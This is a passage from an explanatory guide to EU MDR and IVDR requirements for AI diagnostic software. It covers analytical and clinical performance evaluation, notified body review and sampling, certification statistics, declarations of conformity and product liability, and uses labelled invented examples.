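|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same sample, same analyser, measured again | Same slide, same scanner, scanned again |
| Reproducibility | Same sample in different laboratories | Same slide on different scanners and at different sites |
| Interference | Pigment from burst blood cells | Pen marks, folded tissue, air bubbles, blur |
| Limit of detection | Lowest detectable concentration | Smallest area of cancer the software reliably finds |
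| Carryover | Traces of the previous sample | A fragment of another patient's tissue on the slide |
| Specimen stability | Hours in a refrigerator | Years in an archive while the stain fades |

Testing repeatability in this sense requires putting the same slide back in the scanner and scanning it again, because the variation comes from the slide and the scanner. Running the software twice on the same image file does not test this. The same release on the same computer should give the same answer every time, so agreement would be close to 100% even for a poor network.

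The company therefore scans 120 slides three times on each of three scanner models, which gives 1,080 images. On one model, the software gives the same grade in all three scans for 115 slides, or 96%. When the company compares one scan from each model, the grades match for only 102 slides, or 85%. If most of the 18 mismatches are between groups 1 and 2, the choice of scanner could affect whether a man has treatment.

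Stains need a different study design, because a laboratory can't easily stain the same slice again. The company can send neighbouring slices from the same tissue block to several laboratories. Neighbouring slices are not identical, so some of the disagreement will come from the tissue rather than the stain. To estimate how much, the company also has one laboratory stain several neighbouring slices in the same way.

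Software versions are easier to compare. The company runs the new release on the same 1,080 stored images, so any change in the grades must come from the software or the computer. This comparison shows which grades changed but not which are right, so the company still has to check the grades against the reference standard.

The MDCG expects manufacturers to test every specimen type and sampling condition in the intended purpose, and to justify any analytical measure they leave out. The biopsy company's statement names no scanner, so a reviewer could reasonably read it as covering all scanners. The company should name the three scanner models it tested or explain why the results extend to others.

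### Clinical performance

Clinical performance is the device's ability to give results that correlate with the patient's condition, in the intended population and with the intended users. The company compares the software's grades with those of a panel of specialist pathologists. Because the intended users are ordinary pathologists, the company also tests whether they grade more accurately with the software than without it.

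The IVDR is stricter than the MDR about when such a study is necessary. The MDR makes a clinical investigation the default only for class III devices and implants. The IVDR requires a clinical performance study in every class unless the manufacturer can justify relying on other sources, such as the literature or published experience from routine testing. But the study may use archived specimens, so it can be much cheaper than a trial. Additional rules apply if the results influence patients' care during the study or if patients undergo an invasive procedure only for the study. These rules normally don't apply to a study of archived biopsies.

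The MDCG recommends following ISO 20916, the standard for clinical performance studies on human specimens. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the 2024 edition was not yet harmonised in September 2026.

The clinical benefit also differs. The pneumothorax company promises shorter waits and has to measure them. Under the IVDR, the benefit of a diagnostic test lies mainly in accurate medical information, because the patient's outcome depends on other tests and treatments. The biopsy company therefore doesn't have to show that men live longer unless it makes that claim in a brochure.

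A sensitivity result can easily end up in the wrong report. The MDCG defines analytical sensitivity as the ability to distinguish two close concentrations of a marker. The pneumothorax company measured diagnostic sensitivity. A writer used to the MDR might see nothing wrong with "Sensitivity 95%" in an analytical performance report, but it would probably be a clinical result.

### A published validation

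*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition called PANDA, in which 1,290 developers trained programs on 10,616 digitised biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden. The organisers then ran a selection of the programs on biopsies the developers had never seen, including external sets of 741 from the United States and 330 from Europe, with reference grades from specialist pathologists.

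The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of the distance between the two groups, so confusing groups 1 and 2 counts as 1 and confusing groups 1 and 5 counts as 16. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.862 on the American set (95% interval 0.840 to 0.884) and 0.868 on the European set (0.835 to 0.900). The programs missed few cancers but wrongly reported cancer in about a quarter of the benign American biopsies and a sixth of the benign European ones.

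This is strong evidence that networks can learn to grade biopsies from hospitals that supplied no training images. It helps the biopsy company establish the state of the art. It doesn't prove the performance of the company's own software, which wasn't in the competition, or show how pathologists would respond to the false alarms.

The weighted kappa can also be high when the software often makes the errors that matter most to patients. Suppose a test set has 100 benign biopsies and 100 in each grade group, and the software puts 40 of the group 1 biopsies in group 2 and grades the rest correctly. The weighted kappa is about 0.99, yet 40% of the men whose cancer might only need monitoring get a grade that suggests treatment. The company should therefore also report the full table of grades, with a separate acceptance criterion for the boundary between groups 1 and 2.

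### Combining the reports

The company combines the three reports in the performance evaluation report and judges whether the evidence supports every claim. It explains how it gathered the evidence, includes its literature search and compares the results with the state of the art. The acceptance criteria come from the performance evaluation plan, which the MDCG expects to include thresholds for judging benefit and risk.

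The company also has to connect the evidence with its risk file. The MDCG notes that a diagnostic device usually causes harm indirectly, through a wrong, late, missing or unclear result. For example, a blurred scan could make the software miss a small cancer, the pathologist could accept the negative result, and the man would go untreated. The company can estimate how likely the software is to miss the cancer from its analytical tests, but it needs the study with pathologists to estimate how likely they are to accept the wrong result.

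| | Clinical evaluation report | Performance evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | MDR Article 61 and Annex XIV | IVDR Article 56 and Annex XIII |
| Questions for software | Valid clinical association, technical performance, clinical performance | Scientific validity, analytical performance, clinical performance |
| Separate report on each question | Not required | Required, unless the manufacturer justifies an omission |
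| Main study types | Clinical investigations; retrospective studies for much software | Analytical and clinical performance studies |
| Study standard | ISO 14155 | ISO 20916 |
| Plan | Clinical evaluation plan | Performance evaluation plan |
| Follow-up after release | Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) | Post-market performance follow-up (PMPF) |

The questions in a clinical evaluation and a performance evaluation are similar enough that a company can reuse its methods for literature searches and statistics. But it can't just replace "clinical evaluation" with "performance evaluation" throughout the document, because the result would still lack the separate reports and the tests of scanners and stains.

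### Transition dates

The IVDR has applied since 26 May 2022, but many older products can stay on sale for longer under the previous directive. HPRA's *IVDR transitional provisions*, from the Irish regulator, gives the end dates, which a 2024 amendment extended. To benefit, manufacturers also have to meet earlier deadlines for applying to a notified body and signing an agreement with it:

| IVDR class | Application | Agreement | End of transition |
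|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 May 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 31 December 2027 |
| C | 26 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 | 31 December 2028 |
| B, and A if sterile | 26 May 2027 | 26 September 2027 | 31 December 2029 |

Products that needed a notified body's certificate under the old directive follow the dates for class D. DNV's *Class C IVD manufacturers* explains that most class C products did not need one, because their manufacturers could declare conformity themselves. A manufacturer of older biopsy software can no longer use the extension if it missed the 2026 deadlines.

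The transition also ends early if the manufacturer significantly changes the design or intended purpose. A company that retrains its machine-learning software therefore has to consider whether the change is significant. New products get no transition, so the hypothetical biopsy software needs a full performance evaluation before its first sale.

Trevino points out that a large share of diagnostic products still rely on the old directive. A hospital therefore can't assume from a CE mark that a notified body has reviewed a program's performance evaluation report.

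### Software made within one health institution

A university hospital could also train a grading network on its own archive and use it without a CE mark. Like the MDR, the IVDR partially exempts devices that health institutions make and use themselves (Article 5(5)), but not if they are manufactured on an industrial scale or transferred to another legal entity. Health institutions under the IVDR include laboratories that serve patients but don't treat them.

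The hospital still needs evidence that the network works. Its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189, the quality standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG 2022-2 doesn't apply to in-house devices, but its three questions are a sensible way to organise the evidence. From the end of 2030, the hospital must also justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

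Laboratories strongly oppose this last condition, which the Commission has proposed to delete. In a position statement for Europe's federation of laboratory medicine, Cobbaert, Neumaier and colleagues (2026) regard the condition as a privilege for industry and estimate that about 9,000 of 40,000 tests disappeared in the move to the IVDR. They add that in-house tests can make up half or more of a laboratory's range for rare and niche conditions. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 medical societies, also supports the deletion, arguing that accreditation and external quality checks already protect patients. In an information sheet, the Alliance (2026) states that laboratories don't intend to compete with CE-marked products.

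The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) calls simpler rules for health institutions broadly beneficial but wants to safeguard CE marking. Without a safeguard, a company could pay for studies and a notified body's review while a hospital used a similar program without either.

The laboratories' case is strongest for rare diseases, where few companies would recover the cost of certification. It is weaker for prostate cancer, which is common enough to attract commercial products. ISO 15189 accreditation mainly shows that a laboratory works competently, but a competent laboratory can still train a network on too few slides.

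On the other hand, a hospital's own network only has to work with that hospital's scanner, stains and patients, and the hospital can test it on exactly those. This advantage disappears if the hospital passes the network on, which the Commission's proposal would allow in some cases. The receiving laboratory would then have to repeat the scanner and stain tests on its own slides, because it could not infer the network's performance there from the first hospital's results.

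## How a notified body reviews the file, and what certified products show

The manufacturer chooses a notified body designated for its type of device and pays the assessment fees. Most manufacturers take the route in Annex IX, which combines a quality system audit with a review of technical documentation. This route accounts for about 92% of the MDR applications broken down by procedure in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey of all 53 notified bodies for the European Commission.

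### From application to certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 Annex IX* (2017) lists what the manufacturer must send. The pneumothorax company submits its quality manual and procedures, a draft declaration of conformity, its clinical evaluation plan and its plans for monitoring the program after release. It also declares in writing that it has not applied to another notified body for the same quality system, or gives details of any earlier application. This makes it harder to apply to several notified bodies and choose the most lenient one.

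The notified body reads the technical documentation to prepare for the audit. Auditors then visit the company and, where appropriate, its suppliers. At least one auditor must have experience of assessing the technology concerned. At this company, the auditors might ask for the dated record of the locked thresholds, proof that the radiologists who labelled the images were competent, and the agreement with the university spin-off. Even if the file describes a sound procedure for each of these, the auditors have to find out whether the staff follow it.

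Under Annex VII of the EU regulation, reviewers may not assess a former employer or consultancy client for three years after joining the notified body. Their pay may not depend on the results of their assessments, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the assessment. These rules protect individual reviewers from pressure better than they protect the organisation, which earns its income from the companies it assesses.

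A certificate is valid for at most five years. Auditors return at least once every 12 months and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) illustrates why documents alone are not enough with the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that for several years made breast implants with industrial silicone, contrary to what its notified body had approved. A software company could do something similar by testing one model file and shipping another, so an auditor could usefully compare the package that hospitals install with the release in the technical documentation.

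### Which files the notified body reads

The notified body does not read every file. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) sets out how many it must assess before it issues a certificate:

| Devices | Files assessed before the certificate |
|---|---|
| MDR class III, and class IIb implants except simple types such as sutures and dental fillings | Every device |
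| Other MDR class IIb devices | At least one per generic device group |
| MDR class IIa | At least one per category |
| IVDR class D | Every device |
| IVDR class C | At least one per generic device group |
| IVDR class B | At least one per category |
| IVDR class B and C devices for self-testing or use near the patient, and companion diagnostics, which show whether a medicine suits a patient | Every device |

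A category is one of the broad codes that define what a notified body may assess. A generic device group is usually narrower and comes from the European device nomenclature. Sampling reduces the number of files reviewed but not the depth of each review. The notified body checks a sampled class IIb file against all the safety and performance requirements, as it would a class III file.

The pneumothorax company and the biopsy software company each sell only one device, so the notified body reads the whole file before issuing the certificate. For a manufacturer with forty class IIb programs in one generic device group, the notified body has to read one file at the start, and the guidance expects it to sample 15% of the devices, or six, while the certificate is valid. Van Garsse's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released* explains that since December 2024 notified bodies may reduce this share to 5%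 until a full revision of the guidance appears. That would be two of the forty, but a separate minimum of one file a year keeps the total higher.

More than thirty of these programs can therefore carry the notified body's number next to the CE mark even though no reviewer has read their files. A hospital can't tell from the certificate which programs' files were reviewed, because for most class IIb devices the notified body certifies only the quality system. The hospital can ask the manufacturer whether the notified body has assessed the file for a particular program, and ask to see the report.

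Manufacturers and notified bodies disagree about how much sampling is worthwhile. MedTech Europe's *Sampling under In Vitro Diagnostics Regulation* (2025) argues that notified bodies spend most of their time sampling diagnostic tests in classes B and C instead of examining class D tests, which carry the highest risk. The TÜV Association's *Sampling Alternative proposal*, from a German group whose members include notified bodies, concedes that the present system burdens small manufacturers disproportionately. But it opposes the Commission's plan to replace yearly file reviews for class IIa and IIb devices with reviews only when a specific concern arises.

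The TÜV Association's members earn fees from these reviews, so they have an interest in keeping them. But their argument is fairly strong for diagnostic software, because errors such as missed pneumothoraces often go unnoticed after release and so would raise no concern.

### The reviewer's own judgement

The notified body writes a clinical evaluation assessment report for each file it assesses under the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Clinical evaluation assessment report template* (2020), or MDCG 2020-13, sets the report's minimum content. The reviewer assesses the device description, the evaluation plan, any claim of equivalence, the state of the art, the literature, the clinical investigations, the follow-up plans and the instructions for use. The reviewer ticks the box for full compliance only after the manufacturer has resolved every non-compliance in that part. In rare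 cases, a minor non-compliance may remain open, with a deadline.

A reviewer who merely summarised the manufacturer's report would not meet the requirements of Annex IX, because the notified body must verify the manufacturer's conclusions. It must use reviewers with sufficient clinical expertise and, if necessary, outside specialists who know the condition. For the pneumothorax program, the work could look like this (the findings are invented):

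| The company's position | What the reviewer examines | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter waits benefit patients | Whether the literature links waiting time with harm | Convincing for tension pneumothorax, weaker for small, stable cases |
| A sensitivity of 90% is sufficient | Whether the 85% limit reflects the state of the art and dates from before the test | Acceptable, although the program passed by a single image |
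| The misses on portable films are an acceptable risk | Whether the risk file, clinical evaluation and instructions use the same figures | The instructions give only the overall sensitivity |
| Radiologists read unflagged images as carefully as before | Whether the study with radiologists tested this | Unresolved if the study measured only reading order |

The first row concerns a surrogate endpoint, and the template requires the reviewer to judge whether the manufacturer has justified any such endpoints. The reviewer must also judge the literature search. The Medical Device Coordination Group does not accept a search limited to the manufacturer's own product, and it expects a full list of excluded articles with reasons. The company therefore submits its list of the 393 papers it rejected as well as the 19 it used.

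At the end, the reviewer makes a clear recommendation to the person who decides on the certificate. The recommendation can include conditions, a shorter period of validity or milestones for reviewing new data.

The notified body makes its own judgement, but normally bases it on the manufacturer's data. It may leave testing to the manufacturer, and its reviewers usually have no labelled X-rays on which to run the program. If the manufacturer had adjusted the program's threshold after seeing the test results and left this out of the file, the clinical reviewer would probably not notice. An auditor who examined the dated records on site would be more likely to notice.

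### Common deficiencies and the exchange of questions

Many questions concern contradictions. In its guidance on clinical evaluation, BSI warns manufacturers to expect a challenge if device details, specifications or claims differ between documents. It points out that documents can become inconsistent because manufacturers update them on different schedules. For example, the pneumothorax company might revise its risk file for release 2.3 in May while its clinical evaluation report from March still describes release 2.2. Each document could be correct for its release, but together they would not show that release 2.3 is safe.

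BSI also lists vague claims among the common pitfalls. Its software course distinguishes non-clinical testing of an algorithm from clinical data generated in real use, so the company should be ready to justify treating the results on stored X-rays as clinical data. Reviewers may add questions from the notified bodies' AI questionnaire. Team-NB's list of common faults includes several that a reviewer can spot without clinical knowledge, such as "not applicable" without a reason.

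The number of rounds of questions depends largely on the company's answers. In the worked example, the reviewer asks why a sensitivity of 77.5% on portable films is acceptable. The company replies that overall sensitivity is 90%, which is correct but doesn't answer the question, so the reviewer asks again. In its second reply, the company explains that patients with a pneumothorax on a portable film still gain about 27 minutes on average. It also corrects the instructions to show both sensitivities and commits to testing the program on at least 200 more pneumothoraces on portable films within a year. The reviewer accepts this and makes the new test a milestone. The company could have given the second answer first, since its clinical evaluation report already contained the 27-minute estimate.

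Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), notified bodies will have to work to maximum times, which apply to agreements signed from 25 February 2027:

| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Review of the complete application and signing of the contract | 30 days |
| Audit of the quality system | 120 days |
| Assessment of the technical documentation | 90 days |
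| Decision and certificate | 20 days |

The audit and the file assessment run in parallel, so the steps add up to 170 days. The notified body may stop the clock while the manufacturer answers questions, normally up to four times during the audit and four times during the file assessment. It may not refuse a certificate merely because it has used up the time or the interruptions. Because the number of rounds is limited, an evasive answer does more harm to both the manufacturer and the notified body.

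### Applications, certificates and delays

The Austrian National Public Health Institute published its latest results on 2 July 2026. They cover the period from each notified body's designation to 28 February 2026:

| | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | 52 | 19 |
| Applications | 32,898 | 3,418 |
| Certificates | 18,010 | 2,318 |
| Refused applications | 989 | 145 |
| Notified bodies that consider more than half of submissions complete | 14 | 5 |
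| Notified bodies that usually take 13 to 18 months for a quality-system certificate | 62% | 50% |
| Notified bodies that usually take 13 to 18 months for quality-system and product certificates together | 51% | 67% |

A second count in the same survey gives 31,902 MDR and 3,723 IVDR applications. The duration percentages cover only notified bodies that have issued such certificates, and duration is measured from the signing of the contract. None of the figures separates software from other devices.

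Dividing certificates by applications would not give a pass rate, because one application can lead to several certificates, many applications are still under review, and 9,724 of the MDR applications concern changes to existing certificates. The backlog seems to be shrinking relative to incoming work. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers 41 of the notified bodies, the total number of MDR certificates rose by 44% during 2025, while the total number of applications rose by 24%.

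Notified bodies refused about 3% of MDR applications, but this low rate doesn't show that they are lenient. The most common reasons for refusal were that the device fell outside the notified body's designation (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%). Another 16% concerned a wrong decision on whether the product was a device or on its class. There is no separate category for weak clinical evidence, although some notified bodies mentioned unresolved non-conformities under "other". A company with weak evidence can also withdraw its application, narrow its claims or run another study, and it is then not counted among the refusals.

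At 38 of the 52 MDR notified bodies, half or fewer of the submissions contain the expected documents. This counts only whether the documents are present, before any review of their content. A manufacturer can identify most missing documents with a checklist, and they are easier to supply than missing evidence.

Manufacturers also account for much of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in a 2025 round of the survey, 58% of the process time was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. At that split, the notified body would have the file for about six months of a 15-month review. The new limits would cut this to 140 days after the contract, or less than five months. The other nine months or so would depend on how quickly the manufacturer answered.

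### What researchers have found about certified products

Since the file and the assessment report are normally confidential, outsiders can judge certified products only by what manufacturers and researchers publish. In 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found none for 64 of them. Most of the papers they found measured technical performance or diagnostic accuracy. Only 18 of the 100 products had a published study of broader effects, such as those on doctors' decisions, patients' outcomes or costs.

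A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues, published in 2025, covered 173 products and literature up to March 2023. The share of products with at least one peer-reviewed paper had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18% to 31%. But about 59 products still had no paper, almost as many as in the first survey. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor.

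Neither survey is a good test of review under the MDR. The first used data from before the regulation applied in May 2021, and in 2023 many products could still rely on the old directive. The surveys also counted publications without access to the manufacturers' files. If the pneumothorax company had published nothing, it would have been listed as having no evidence, despite its test on 1,000 images from three outside hospitals and its replay of past worklists. Counting publications can also overstate the evidence for a product if the papers describe a release that the manufacturer has since replaced.

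In 2024, Fehr and colleagues examined how much the public can learn about a product from any source. They collected public documentation on 14 certified radiology products from manufacturers' websites, scientific papers and Eudamed, the European device database. All 14 were in class IIb, like the pneumothorax program. They scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing, ethics and limits of use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation often lacked information about training data and limits on use.

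The result shows that a hospital comparing these products would often have been unable to find out whether the training images came from patients like its own. It also could not have distinguished a manufacturer with strong unpublished evidence from one whose file no reviewer had sampled. A low score can't show that a product is unsafe or that its notified body overlooked something, and some of the questions go beyond what the MDR requires.

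### Public summaries and trade secrets

Article 32 of the MDR requires manufacturers of class III and implantable devices, except custom-made and investigational devices, to write a summary of safety and clinical performance. It describes the intended purpose, the alternatives, the clinical evaluation and the remaining risks. The notified body validates it, and the public can read it through Eudamed. Article 29 of the IVDR requires a similar summary for class C and D tests, except devices for performance studies.

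The biopsy software needs a public summary because it is in class C, while the pneumothorax program, in class IIb, does not. If the pneumothorax company had made the stronger claim that its program "diagnoses" the condition, the program would have been in class III and would have needed a summary too.

Article 109 of the EU MDR otherwise requires those involved in applying the regulation to protect trade secrets and commercially confidential information, unless disclosure is in the public interest. Manufacturers can still publish their own results.

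Hospitals have a practical reason to want them. A hospital that takes many portable films, for example, needs the program's sensitivity on those films alone to estimate how it will perform on its patients. Outside researchers could also look for errors that a notified body missed, and later studies could test the weaknesses a manufacturer already knew about.

A manufacturer can reply that the file contains years of work. A competitor could use the training settings, rejected models and detailed risk controls to build a similar program without bearing the cost. Publishing only the test results would avoid this but could still be unfair. A company that tested its program on difficult portable films might appear to have a worse product than one that tested on clear upright images, and buyers might choose the product that had the easier test.

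The objection about copying is strong for code, weights and training methods, but much weaker for results. A competitor who knows that a network found 31 of 40 pneumothoraces on portable films learns almost nothing about how to build one. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the devices it clears, and those for programs that flag pneumothorax typically include sensitivity, specificity and the size of the test set. The risk of unfair comparison is a reason to publish the composition of the test set along with the results. Until the law requires this for class IIb software, a hospital can make it a condition of purchase and, if necessary, sign a confidentiality agreement to see the rest.

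## The declaration of conformity and who answers for it

Once the notified body has issued its certificate, the pneumothorax company can sign the EU declaration of conformity. Article 19 of the MDR and Article 17 of the IVDR require the declaration, and Annex IV of each regulation lists its contents.

### A completed specimen

This specimen follows the ten items in Annex IV of the MDR. (The names, numbers and dates are invented.)

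| Annex IV item | Entry for the pneumothorax program |
|---|---|
| 1. Manufacturer, registration number and address; authorised representative, if any | Beispiel Imaging GmbH, Musterstrasse 1, 12345 Musterstadt, Germany; DE-MF-000000000 |
| 2. Statement of responsibility | We issue this declaration under our sole responsibility as manufacturer. |
| 3. Basic UDI-DI | 0000000PTXFLAG00 |
| 4. Product and intended purpose | PTX Flag, release 2.3, followed by the full statement of intended purpose |
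| 5. Risk class | IIb, under Rule 11 of Annex VIII |
| 6. Statement of conformity | The device conforms to Regulation (EU) 2017/745. |
| 7. Common specifications | None used |
| 8. Notified body, procedure and certificate | Example Cert, number 0000; Annex IX, quality system and technical documentation; certificate QMS-0417 of 21 June 2027 |
| 9. Additional information | None |
| 10. Place, date, name, function and signature | Musterstadt, 28 June 2027; Anna Beispiel, managing director, for Beispiel Imaging GmbH; signature |

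bioMerieux's *EU Declaration of Conformity* for a thyroid antibody test, made under the IVDR, follows the same order. The manufacturer's registration number, FR-MF-000004436, consists of a country code, a code for manufacturers and a serial number.

The Basic UDI-DI is the main identifier of a device model in the EU's system of unique device identification (UDI). A narrower code, the UDI-DI, changes when the manufacturer changes the product's name or version, so the Basic UDI-DI can stay the same when the company moves from release 2.3 to a later one. Annex IV allows the manufacturer to identify the device by its name and Basic UDI-DI alone, but the company adds the release number because a hospital couldn't otherwise tell whether the declaration covers the network tested in VAL-03. The company must therefore revise the declaration for every release, but the MDR already requires it to keep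 the declaration up to date.

The declaration is one of the few documents that must contain the intended purpose, so the company copies the approved wording exactly. If someone shortened it to "diagnoses pneumothorax", the company would be declaring conformity for a class III use that nobody had assessed.

Item 7 covers common specifications but not harmonised standards. The company could list EN ISO 14971 under item 9 but would gain little, because the requirements table already shows which standards it applied and where the evidence is.

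### Why the signature comes last

The declaration usually fits on a page or two because it gives only the conclusion. A hospital can find the class and certificate number in it, but can't use it to judge whether a sensitivity of 77.5% on portable films is acceptable. The evidence for that judgement is in the technical documentation.

Under Article 10 of the MDR, a manufacturer draws up the declaration and affixes the CE mark after demonstrating compliance through the applicable assessment procedure. The company submitted a draft declaration with its application, but it can't sign the final version while the notified body is still asking questions. In the specimen, it signs a week after the certificate date, and only then adds the CE mark and starts selling. A manufacturer of class I software doesn't have to wait for a notified body, but it must finish its own assessment before signing.

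A manufacturer can fill in every item correctly and still sign a false declaration, either because the evidence is wrong or because the product differs from the one in the file. Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants carried a misleading CE mark because the notified body had approved a different product.

### What must match

Several details of the declaration also appear in other places:

| Detail | Where it must match |
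|---|---|
| Manufacturer's name and address | Declaration, certificate, label, Eudamed |
| Product name | Declaration, label, Eudamed |
| Basic UDI-DI | Declaration, relevant certificates, Eudamed |
| Intended purpose | Declaration, instructions, clinical evaluation |
| Risk class | Declaration, Eudamed |
| Notified body's number | Declaration, certificate, next to the CE mark, Eudamed |
| Certificate number | Declaration, certificate, Eudamed |

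Suppose the sales team renames the product "PTX Detect" and changes only the start screen. A hospital that looks up the new name in Eudamed won't find it, and the declaration will still show the old name. The company needs a new UDI-DI for the new name, and it must update the declaration, the label and the database entry. It should also check whether "detect" suggests a broader purpose than the one it declared. For changes that don't need a new UDI-DI, manufacturers have 30 days under the MDR to update the device's record.

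Eudamed also holds the certificate's expiry date, which Annex IV doesn't require in the declaration. A hospital that keeps the declaration but never checks Eudamed could miss that the certificate has expired. However, the MDR expressly warns against assuming that a device conforms because its UDI-DI is in the database.

### Who is responsible under the MDR

Drawing up the declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for the device's compliance with the MDR and every other EU law that applies to it. The manufacturer keeps all of this responsibility even when a notified body has issued a certificate.

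**The person responsible for regulatory compliance.** Article 15 requires every manufacturer to have at least one such person, often called the PRRC. This person needs a relevant degree and at least one year of experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience without the degree. The PRRC has to ensure that:

- someone checks the device's conformity before release
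- the technical documentation and declaration exist and are up to date
- the company meets its duties to monitor the device and report incidents after release

The person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) must normally be an employee. A company with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million may use someone from outside who is permanently available. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), administrative handling of documents alone is not sufficient experience for the role.

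The guidance also suggests that the PRRC can check a release by confirming that every document cited in the requirements table exists and that the test reports are valid and use the right versions of the standards. The PRRC may also assess whether the documents are relevant and consistent, since the existence of a document doesn't prove compliance. At the pneumothorax company, a PRRC who only checked that the instructions existed would have missed that they gave the overall sensitivity but left out the lower figure for portable films.

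Annex IV doesn't require the PRRC to sign the declaration. In the specimen, the managing director signs, which is useful because the person with authority over the launch date also puts their name to the claim of conformity. Whoever signs, the manufacturer must still prove conformity. The MDR also forbids the company to disadvantage the PRRC for doing the job properly. Such treatment can include dismissal, according to the guidance. This protection matters most when the PRRC wants to stop a release that the sales team has already promised to a hospital.

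A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint one authorised representative inside it, by written mandate. The representative verifies that the manufacturer has drawn up the declaration and technical documentation, keeps copies for the authorities and cooperates with them. It must end the mandate if the manufacturer breaches its obligations. If the manufacturer has not met its obligations under Article 10, the representative is jointly liable with it for defective devices. A representative that checks only whether the documents exist therefore takes a considerable risk, even though the MDR doesn't expressly require it to repeat the manufacturer's assessment.

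Importers and distributors must check that the device has a CE mark and a declaration, though distributors may do this by sampling. Neither has to review the evidence. But a reseller takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it changes the intended purpose, modifies the device in a way that may affect compliance, or sells the device under its own name without an agreement that the original manufacturer keeps those obligations. For example, a reseller that lowered the flagging threshold to catch more cases would have to make its own declaration instead of relying on the company's.

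### Keeping the documents, and penalties

The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation, declaration and certificates for at least ten years after it places the last device covered by the declaration on the market, or at least 15 years for implants. If it sells its last copy of release 2.3 in June 2030, it must keep the documents for that release until at least June 2040. For machine-learning software, it would be sensible to also keep the model file and a computer environment that can run it, because a test report is hard to check without the model it describes.

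An authority can request the whole file or a summary. If the documents are incomplete or incorrect, it can restrict sales, withdraw the device or order a recall until the manufacturer supplies correct ones. If the authority believes a device has harmed someone, it must, on request, help the injured patient or their insurer obtain the documentation, unless the courts ordinarily handle such disclosure. This help is subject to data protection and usually to intellectual property rights.

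Article 113 of the MDR lets each member state set its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The penalty for the same false declaration can therefore differ from one country to another.

### Liability to patients

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The company in the specimen starts selling in 2027, so the new rules would cover its program.

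Suppose the program doesn't flag a pneumothorax on a portable chest X-ray, flagged images move ahead of that X-ray in the queue, and the patient dies before a radiologist opens it. The family can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but they must prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the death.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company would point out that its instructions give the sensitivity on portable films, and that no program finds every pneumothorax. The family could reply that the patient never saw the instructions, and that courts must take into account any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The company probably has the better argument as long as the hospital knew the figure. Its position would be much weaker if the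 instructions had still given only the overall figure of 90%.

Evidence from the technical documentation could decide the case. If the family makes a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The results for portable films in VAL-03 and the entry for hazard H-12 would be obvious candidates. The court presumes that the program was defective if the company withholds this evidence, or if the family shows that the program breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm. The MDR requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, so a missing figure in the instructions could trigger the second presumption. The company may rebut either presumption.

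The declaration and the CE mark do not in themselves protect a manufacturer from liability. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence wouldn't help here, because the company had measured the weakness itself. The company can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, or reduce it because a radiologist contributed to the harm.

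The university spin-off that trained the first version of the network could also be liable if its network was a defective component that made the program defective. But if the spin-off was a small enterprise when it supplied the network, and the company, as the manufacturer, waived its right to recover costs from it, the company bears the loss.

The MDR separately requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for such claims, in proportion to the device's class and type and the company's size.

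Unlike the MDR, the directive takes effect through national laws. In Germany, a new Product Liability Act is due to replace the current one on 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### When a consultant or a language model wrote the text

These duties don't depend on who wrote the file. If the file wrongly states that the program has a sensitivity of 90% on portable films, the manufacturer is equally responsible whether the sentence came from an employee, a consultant or a language model. The company may be able to recover its losses from the consultant under their contract, but that doesn't affect the patient's claim. A consultancy takes on duties under the MDR only if it also fills a role defined by the law, such as authorised representative.

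The product liability directive leads to a similar result. The spin-off's network is a component because it is part of the program. A tool used to help write the clinical evaluation report is not part of the program, so its supplier would probably not be liable to the patient as a component manufacturer.

In practice, a company that uses generated text in its documentation has to organise its checks differently. An engineer who writes a risk report has usually looked at the test results, so at least one person knows where each figure came from. With generated text, there may be no such person until the company appoints someone to check the statements against the records. The managing director who signs the declaration can't read the whole file and has to rely on that person's work. The declaration itself also needs checking, since a tool can easily fill in the form with a plausible but wrong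 class or certificate number.

### One declaration for several laws

Some devices fall under several EU laws that require a declaration. A wireless patient monitor, for example, must also meet the rules for radio equipment. For these devices, Article 19 of the MDR requires a single declaration that identifies all the laws concerned. The CE mark then indicates conformity with all of them.

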